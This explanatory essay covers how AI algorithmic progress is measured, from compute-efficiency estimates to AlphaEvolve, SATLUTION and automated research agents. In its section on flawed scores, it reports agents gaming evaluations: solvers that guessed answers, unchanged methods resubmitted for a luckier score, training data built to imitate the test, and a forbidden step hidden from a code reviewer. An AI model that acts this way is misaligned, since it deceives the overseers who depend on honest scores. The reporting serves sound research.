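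In the third version, released in March 2026, the puzzles are small games with no instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs, so blind trial and error loses points. In early tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. These are its results at four levels of reasoning before each move:

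| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

More thinking made the test cheaper to run because the model needed fewer actions. It often worked out the rules of a game, wrote them in a compact notation and used them to plan. With o3, by contrast, a higher score cost 172 times as much.

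The software around the model also mattered. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in GPT-5.6. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score without such help by December, at 81.2%. Chollet's foundation now plans a fourth version to test whether AI systems can invent new ideas, not only apply known ones.

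### What a better model is worth in attempts

The AlphaCode results allow a direct conversion between improvements and attempts. With grouping, the largest model solved as many problems from 100,000 samples as it solved from a million without it, so this one idea was worth a factor of ten. The other comparisons work the same way:

| Improvement | Worth in samples |
|---|---|
| Grouping programs by behaviour | 10-fold |
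| Improved fine-tuning | About 30-fold |
| 41 billion parameters instead of 1 billion | About 100-fold |
| Training on general code first | More than 100-fold |
| AlphaCode 2 (2023) instead of AlphaCode | About 10,000-fold |

DeepMind reported that AlphaCode 2, which used the company's newer Gemini model, needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's performance with a million.

It is less clear whether these rates stay constant as the number of attempts grows. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family had nearly identical S-shaped coverage curves, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. This implies that using a better model has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. Li and colleagues found that larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. The two findings may be compatible, because an S-curve steepens towards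 its middle and AlphaCode's models were all on the lower part.

Larger models also take more compute to run and to train. Each sample from AlphaCode's 41-billion-parameter model took roughly 37 times as much compute as one from the 1-billion-parameter model, which reduces the larger model's 100-fold advantage in samples to less than threefold in compute. Its initial training took about 60 times as much compute as the smaller model's. Under the usual rules of thumb, and assuming 300 tokens (word pieces) per program, the larger model would have to attempt about 600,000 problems before its savings offset the extra training. A single contest has far too few problems for that, but a coding assistant with millions of users would soon reach that number. This estimate leaves out the problems that only the larger model can solve.

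Greenblatt's $40,000 likewise excluded the cost of training GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published that cost, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the earlier GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is over 2,500 times Greenblatt's figure. Only a tiny share of the training cost belongs to the puzzles, because the training also served millions of other users. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only the puzzles, so the 67 cents cover the whole training run, though not the experiments that led to the design. The network scored 44% on the public puzzles, where Greenblatt's system had scored 50%, and solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

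Search can also raise a model's chance of success per attempt. Developers train reasoning models by having them try many problems, checking the answers automatically, and adjusting the models to make successful attempts more likely. The finished model then needs fewer tries, just as AlphaZero's network needed to examine fewer positions after millions of games against itself. Frieder's system records its agents' attempts for the same purpose, and one of the submissions used a model trained this way.

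## Language-model training: which ideas account for the gains

AlphaCode's results showed that a better model can replace many attempts. Language models have improved partly because developers use far more compute to train them, and partly because each unit of compute now achieves more. Researchers call the second source of improvement algorithmic progress, although the term usually includes gains from better training data.

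### How much compute a fixed result takes

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. At a loss of 5.3 the correct token typically gets a probability of 0.5%, and at 2.7 it gets about 7%. If reaching a certain loss took 100 units of compute in one year and 25 units two years later, algorithms became four times as efficient over those two years, and the compute needed halved every year.

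Published models rarely allow such a neat comparison, because they differ in size, data and date all at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore fitted a formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

L = A / (N e^(gY))^α + B / (D e^(hY))^β

L is the loss on a standard set of text, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the number of years since a starting date. The constants g and h are the yearly rates at which each parameter and each token become more effective. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h.

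By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, which later work often quotes for 2012–2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so algorithms supplied a little over 40% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

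Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly. The largest models were also the newest, so the effects of size and date are hard to separate, much as in the regressions on chess programs. The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and these fitted almost as well, so the data can't show whether the gains depend on scale. A later estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), made the same assumption because too few frontier models exist at different scales to test it.

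### What the separate innovations add

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | What it changes | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps signals at a stable size | 1.87-fold |
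| AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | Adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents where each token stands | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Alters a function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the steps as training goes on | Under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying even these modest figures together overstates the combined gain. Four of the changes should together have given a 3.55-fold gain, but a Transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Removing parts one at a time therefore made them look more important than they were, whereas in AlphaFold 2 it made them look less important, because one part could stand in for another. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where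 it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

The Transformer replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer compares each token directly with the ones before it. Moving from an LSTM to the modern Transformer cut the compute needed to reach this loss by a factor of 7.9. From other studies, Gundlach and colleagues added factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these come to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

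### Why a better exponent gives a growing gain

The missing factor may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each family with a curve of the form

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. For LSTMs they found A = 39.7 and a = 0.067. For a Transformer in the style of 2017 they found A = 74.9 and a = 0.089.

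The difference between 0.067 and 0.089 looks trivial. But halving the avoidable part of the loss takes 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000 times as much compute, with an LSTM, and 2^(1/0.089), or about 2,400 times as much, with a Transformer. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 13. Setting the two curves equal gives the gain in terms of the Transformer's compute:

f(C) = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

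If the two exponents were the same, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be constant.

| Transformer's compute (operations) | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.4 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 6.5 |
| 10^17 | 4.2 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 3.4 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 |
| 10^22 | 2.7 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

The gain grows from row to row although the Transformer stays the same, just as the burglars' advantage grew with longer locks.

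The last row assumes that developers divided their compute well between a larger model and more data, but at first they did not. A rule published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data for each tenfold increase in compute. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at roughly equal rates. The correction made little difference at 10^20 operations but reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the original switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 to the correction, and only 2.6 to everything else they counted.

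These multiply to about 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues reported a total of 6,930 in November 2025, and the abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gives the same figure. The lower figure comes from a revision that cites work from September 2026. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for nearly 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

### How far the curves can be trusted

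The close match with 22,000 is weaker support than it seems, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations and the total depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which would have included almost any earlier estimate.

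Tuning could also change the exponents. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few did the same for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the one tested. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts. Small tests can also miss differences between newer designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the differences can nearly disappear in carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a common size for academic studies.

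The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. Such a model contains many small "expert" sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can store far more than it uses at any one step. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the saving grows with compute, reaching more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations for a very sparse design. They then built a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and it matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens. In a discussion of the Gundlach paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a commenter drew estimates of 3 to 6 from another study. The commenter explained that simpler comparisons come out lower because they give both kinds of model the same ratio of data to active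 parameters, while mixture-of-experts models need more data to reach their best performance.

The existence of scale-dependent gains is therefore much better supported than their exact size.

### A few ideas, or better data

On one reading of this evidence, a few ideas produced most of the gains, and they helped more as compute rose. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used the paper's earlier, higher figures to estimate what the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. The estimate is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

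The researcher Steve Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, reached a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold. He calls the 8-month halving time mostly an artefact, because the method counts the growing advantage of an old idea as new progress. One commenter replied that the data include many models of different sizes and dates from after 2018, which should in principle show whether newer models do better at equal compute. The commenter conceded, however, that size and date are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

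Others object that the measure leaves out much of what made models useful. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2 almost entirely because of its training data, since the two have practically the same architecture and training setup. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to text they select or generate for the tasks they care about, and they pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge offered his claim about data as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

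In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran what was in effect a swap experiment with data in place of hardware. They combined seven published training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

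The two gains overlap more than those figures suggest. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the effects as mostly independent because the benchmark scores roughly add up, but that does not mean that the compute savings multiply.

Their result also conflicts less with the first reading than the paper's title implies. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the gain from the largest idea. It uses small training runs, where methods whose benefits grow with scale help little. It also scores models on how well they answer questions, while Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues use loss on ordinary text. Data selected for its educational value can teach a model to answer exam questions without making it much better at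 predicting a random web page.

Careful data selection may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen text, while a large one has room for mediocre text as well and would otherwise have to train repeatedly on a small, clean collection. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. If that holds generally, the factor of 12 would shrink at the frontier while the Transformer's advantage grew.

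Post-training is harder to fit into either account. It includes teaching a model to follow instructions and training it to reason at length, and it can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its pretraining loss. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho acknowledged that his 2024 estimate omits these gains and that other estimates capture them poorly, because companies publish little about the compute involved. An earlier estimate he co-wrote found that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. His best guess for all improvements together is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a million-fold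 gain, and Ho doubts that the differences between the two models' architectures could explain it.

Part of such a gain can come from compute that isn't counted. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT for about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

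Tuning and engineering matter too, though their effect is hard to isolate. Byrnes examined nanochat, a small open project that in 2026 matched GPT-2's benchmark score for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He splits the roughly 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. A reply pointed out that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019, so engineering has mostly kept pace with larger clusters. It also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, equalled two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as evidence of better methods, but Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books.

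### How the decisive ideas were found

The Transformer came from a reasoned change to existing translation networks, not from an enormous computation. Since 2014, those networks had used attention, the operation that compares tokens, but only as an addition to a design that read one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) kept the attention and removed the step-by-step reading so that a chip could process all the words of a training sentence at once. Its largest model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, or 28 GPU-days, whereas Zoph and Le's architecture search had used up to 22,400 GPU-days.

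However, looking only at the final run leaves out the trials before it. A note in the paper credits one author with having "tuned and evaluated countless model variants", but the paper reports results for only about 20. The central idea was an insight, but making it work also took a search, and the paper doesn't show how large that search was.

Robert Jacobs and colleagues described the principle behind mixture-of-experts models in 1991. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used it to build language models with up to 137 billion parameters, placing the experts between LSTM layers. They had to add a penalty to stop the network from sending nearly everything to the same few experts. The idea was thus 26 years old before anyone used it at that scale, and Tian and colleagues trained their 300 models to find good settings for it.

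The Chinchilla correction depended on compute more directly. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training data. Byrnes suggests that the error went uncorrected for two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Smaller improvements can come from trial and error without an explanation. In 2020, Shazeer tested several alternatives to one function inside the Transformer and found that SwiGLU was among the best. He didn't explain why the successful alternatives worked, attributing their success to "divine benevolence".

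Laboratories also use large experiments to reject ideas. According to Ho's essay, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a method with a better scaling exponent may do worse at small scale and pull ahead at large scale. In both cases, a laboratory needs enough compute to tell the good ideas from the bad, even if thinking of them took none.

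## AI systems that search for better algorithms

People supplied the main ideas behind language models, but since 2023 the models have begun to generate algorithms themselves. This makes it harder to distinguish search from insight, because a model's change to an algorithm may be a guess, a technique from its training data or something new.

### Evolving programs with a language model

Most of these systems use the same loop:

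1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
2. The system picks a good earlier version and puts it into a prompt, along with a few others and their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluation function scores the changed program.
5. The system stores the program and its score in a database, which supplies the starting points for later rounds.

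This resembles the evolutionary searches for network designs, except that a language model makes the changes instead of a random number generator.

Google DeepMind (2025) traces the approach to its 2023 system FunSearch, which found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, changes programs of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve also benefits from larger models, whereas FunSearch did not. The two systems mostly worked on different problems, but such a large drop in the number of samples suggests that better models and fuller prompts replaced much of the trial and error.

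### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48, which also works for complex numbers. Unlike some older methods that use fewer than 49, it works on matrices divided into blocks, so its saving of one multiplication in 49 repeats at every level of division. Matrices of size 1,024 (4^5) have five levels, so the total falls by about 10%.

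AlphaEvolve found its 48-multiplication method for 4×4 complex matrices by evolving a program that searched for such methods. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one term per multiplication. The starting program used gradient descent to look for short sums. The evaluation function scored each version of the program on how few terms it needed and how often it reached that number from different random starts. It also rounded the numbers in the terms to whole or half values to ensure that the method was exact.

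The winning program resulted from 15 successive changes. Among other things, they added random noise, a penalty for values far from whole or half numbers, and a schedule that varied the penalty's strength. Noise, penalties and schedules are standard tools in machine learning, so although Novikov and colleagues call several of these ideas original, the originality lies mainly in how the program combined them for this problem. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes, and for some sizes it did better when people put their own ideas into the starting program.

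On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, it found a way to arrange 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. It also lowered the bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

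AlphaEvolve's search also relied on human expertise. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano proposed many of the problems and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

### What it saved Google

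Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should take the next job. Suppose a job would use a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the highest. The last two terms cost least when c and m are equal. A machine with c = m = 0.2 scores −2.4, while one with c = 0.2 and m = 0.4 scores −3.1. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors stand idle. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and engineers can read it and see why it works.

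AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for this kind of tuning. In another test, AlphaEvolve made an attention routine 32% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, although Google's ordinary design software independently found the same saving.

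These savings are valuable at Google's scale but small compared with algorithmic progress as a whole. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls by 1% about every three and a half days.

### Is the evolution necessary?

Novikov and colleagues tested how performance changed when they removed or restricted parts of their system, using matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping). In one version, the language model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. Another left out the background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small language model, and evolving only one function instead of the whole file. Each change made the results significantly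 worse at the same compute budget. The published curves average three runs per version and do not show what share of the improvement came from each part, and the parts probably depend on one another.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared a similar open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with high scores. Every method had $20 per problem. These are five of the nine problems:

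| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
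| Packing circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so its results could partly reflect bad luck. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and no $20 method came close to its result on the touching spheres problem. The results are compatible with AlphaEvolve's ablations, since building on earlier programs helped in both studies. But at this budget, ShinkaEvolve's elaborate rules for choosing among earlier programs added little.

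Changing the problem mattered more than the choice of search method. All the methods, including AlphaEvolve, had lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints also helped ShinkaEvolve find a known circle packing, which it did in all three runs with hints but only one of three without them. As in neural architecture search, people supplied much of the insight by designing the search space.

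### SATLUTION

SAT solvers provide a better test, because annual competitions supply new problems and strong human-written solvers to compete against. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system that evolves complete solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. It started from five human-written solvers from the 2024 competition, all of which already used conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

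In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes to the solver and another wrote them. The new solver had to compile and then handle 115 easy formulas. Next, it had to pass a stricter check on harder formulas, in which a program tested every solution and every proof that no solution existed. Solvers that passed ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, which took 1 to 1.5 hours on 800 processor nodes.

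The final test used the 2025 competition problems, which the search had not used. The best evolved solver solved 347 of them, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same machines. (The winner's official count of 327 came from different hardware.) Two other evolved solvers solved 345 and 344. The search used 90,000 processor hours and cost roughly $11,000 to $15,000, including the language models.

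The project depended on people, who wrote the checking and scoring programs and a set of initial rules covering the basics of SAT solving, correct proofs and safe programming. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, 7 solvers failed and 8 became much worse. In the main run of 70 cycles, 15 crashed or failed the correctness checks and 9 became much worse. Yu, Liang and colleagues also found that the agents struggled when left entirely alone because they lacked "sufficient domain-specific knowledge at the idea level". In the later stages, people therefore set the broader strategy and left the programming to the agents.

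Most of the changes that Yu, Liang and colleagues list are recombination or tuning. The agents added symmetry breaking, which one of the five original solvers already had. They also made much greater use of bandits, rules that try several options and increasingly choose those that have worked. For example, the new solvers used bandits to decide how hard to simplify learned clauses, because heavy simplification helps to prove that no solution exists but slows the search for one. Earlier competition winners had also used bandits, but here they controlled several parts of the solver together. The agents also compressed the lists that solvers use to watch clauses, which saved memory.

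Nobody knows which of these changes produced the 13 extra solutions. The agents added more than 10,000 lines of code, and Yu, Liang and colleagues judged the pieces too entangled to test by removing them individually. A useful control would give an ordinary parameter-tuning program the same five solvers and 90,000 processor hours.

*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) is a follow-up that reports a larger gain on a narrower problem. Agents wrote 414 versions of a solver that imitates a physical system, and the researchers tested the solver on random formulas built around a hidden solution. On formulas with 2,560 variables, the leading design needed a median of 655,000 steps, while a tuned version of the original solver had solved fewer than half of the formulas after 25 million. That is at least a 38-fold reduction in median steps, though not necessarily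 in running time. This comparison does not include the best conventional programs.

The results depended heavily on luck. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same search twice with the same fixed score, one run reached formulas with 2,560 variables and the other stopped at 640.

### What the changes consist of

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs, of 100 rounds each, of four evolutionary systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. A language model classified every edit, and people checked a sample. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score, and adding an outside software library was even more likely to raise it.

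Much of the effort was wasted. In a typical run, the best program was only four to six edits away from the starting one, and about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from tuning numerical settings. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and had a conventional optimiser adjust the settings over 24 trials. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. The structural ideas had therefore mostly arrived by the middle of those runs, and the language model spent the later rounds on work that a conventional optimiser could do with much less computation.

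### Tuning the training of small language models

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the loop to language-model training in a small project, autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a model with about 50 million parameters, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of text, so lower is better. The agent lowered the score to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

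*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with random search and with conventional tuning programs. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs from the same starting point, which scored about 0.991. The conventional methods could change only 14 settings, such as the depth of the network and the learning rates.

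| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, a conventional method | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a conventional method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

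TPE learns which settings are common in good trials and rare in bad ones. It improved the score nearly four times as much as random search did, which wasted 56% of its trials on models too large for the available memory. Guidance clearly mattered, but it did not have to come from a language model. The difference between TPE and the best code-editing agent is well within run-to-run variation. The combined method did best, and the language model made only 30% of its proposals. The language models date from early 2026 or before, and code editing improved with stronger models, so newer ones may do better.

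Several agents can also divide the work. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that three teams of agents, working on the network's design, the optimizer and the training schedule, reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single agent took 65. When the single agent started from a model already at 0.9777, it made 100 attempts without finding any improvement, which suggests that the easy gains on this task run out quickly.

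*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) likewise reports that agents improved all three of its training procedures without human help during the search. As with ASI-Arch's network designs, an improvement on the starting point does not show how well simpler changes would have worked.

### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares AI agents with people on research into making models behave as intended. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Training a small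 open model with each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A method that achieves 90% on one test and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, so agents could not do well by fixing one test and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general ability, and hid one more test from the agents. The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the result on that test.

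For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap, while the human idea closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the researchers. If they worked at an even pace for the full 48 hours, they had made about 20 scored attempts by then, compared with about four human ideas per behaviour. The experiment shows that proposing, testing and revising beats thinking alone, but not that an agent's single proposal is better than a researcher's.

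Search of this kind is also cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours cost at most about $960 in language-model fees, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results. But all the agents had read the same published research, so they were already drawing on human ideas.

In an earlier experiment, agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 and closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers, according to Anthropic.

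### How search exploits a flawed score

All these systems keep the method that scores best, which may not be the one that works best, because chance can raise a score. If a method's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally from method to method, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average method is luck, however many methods compete. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for ways to combine several language-model calls to answer mathematics contest questions. The winning designs did worse when tested again, and worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

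More attempts still help when the errors are random, but they can do harm when the score has a loophole, because later rounds build on any program found to exploit it. Without the initial rules, SATLUTION's agents wrote solvers that stopped early and guessed that a formula had a solution, though the checks caught them. Yu, Liang and colleagues also withheld the competition's official score until after cycle 33, so that the agents would improve the solvers generally instead of tailoring them to that score.

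Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs and excluded it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code.

A score can also mislead when no system has cheated. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs on the hidden cases of past programming contests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's score on the visible cases rose while its rating on the hidden ones fell by 1,610 points. Zhang and colleagues ran one search whose only goal was to solve more formulas with 320 variables. The starting solver already handled formulas of that size, so the search made no progress on larger ones.

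Developers write rules against the shortcuts they can foresee. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets agents the task of training a small language model to a fixed loss in fewer than 3,325 steps. The agents may not enlarge the batch of text used in each step or run the network more than once per step. Either change could reduce the number of steps by adding computation to each one, without reducing the total computation.

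### Research without a score

Much research has no automatic score, and a laboratory has to choose projects before anyone has results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can make such choices in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

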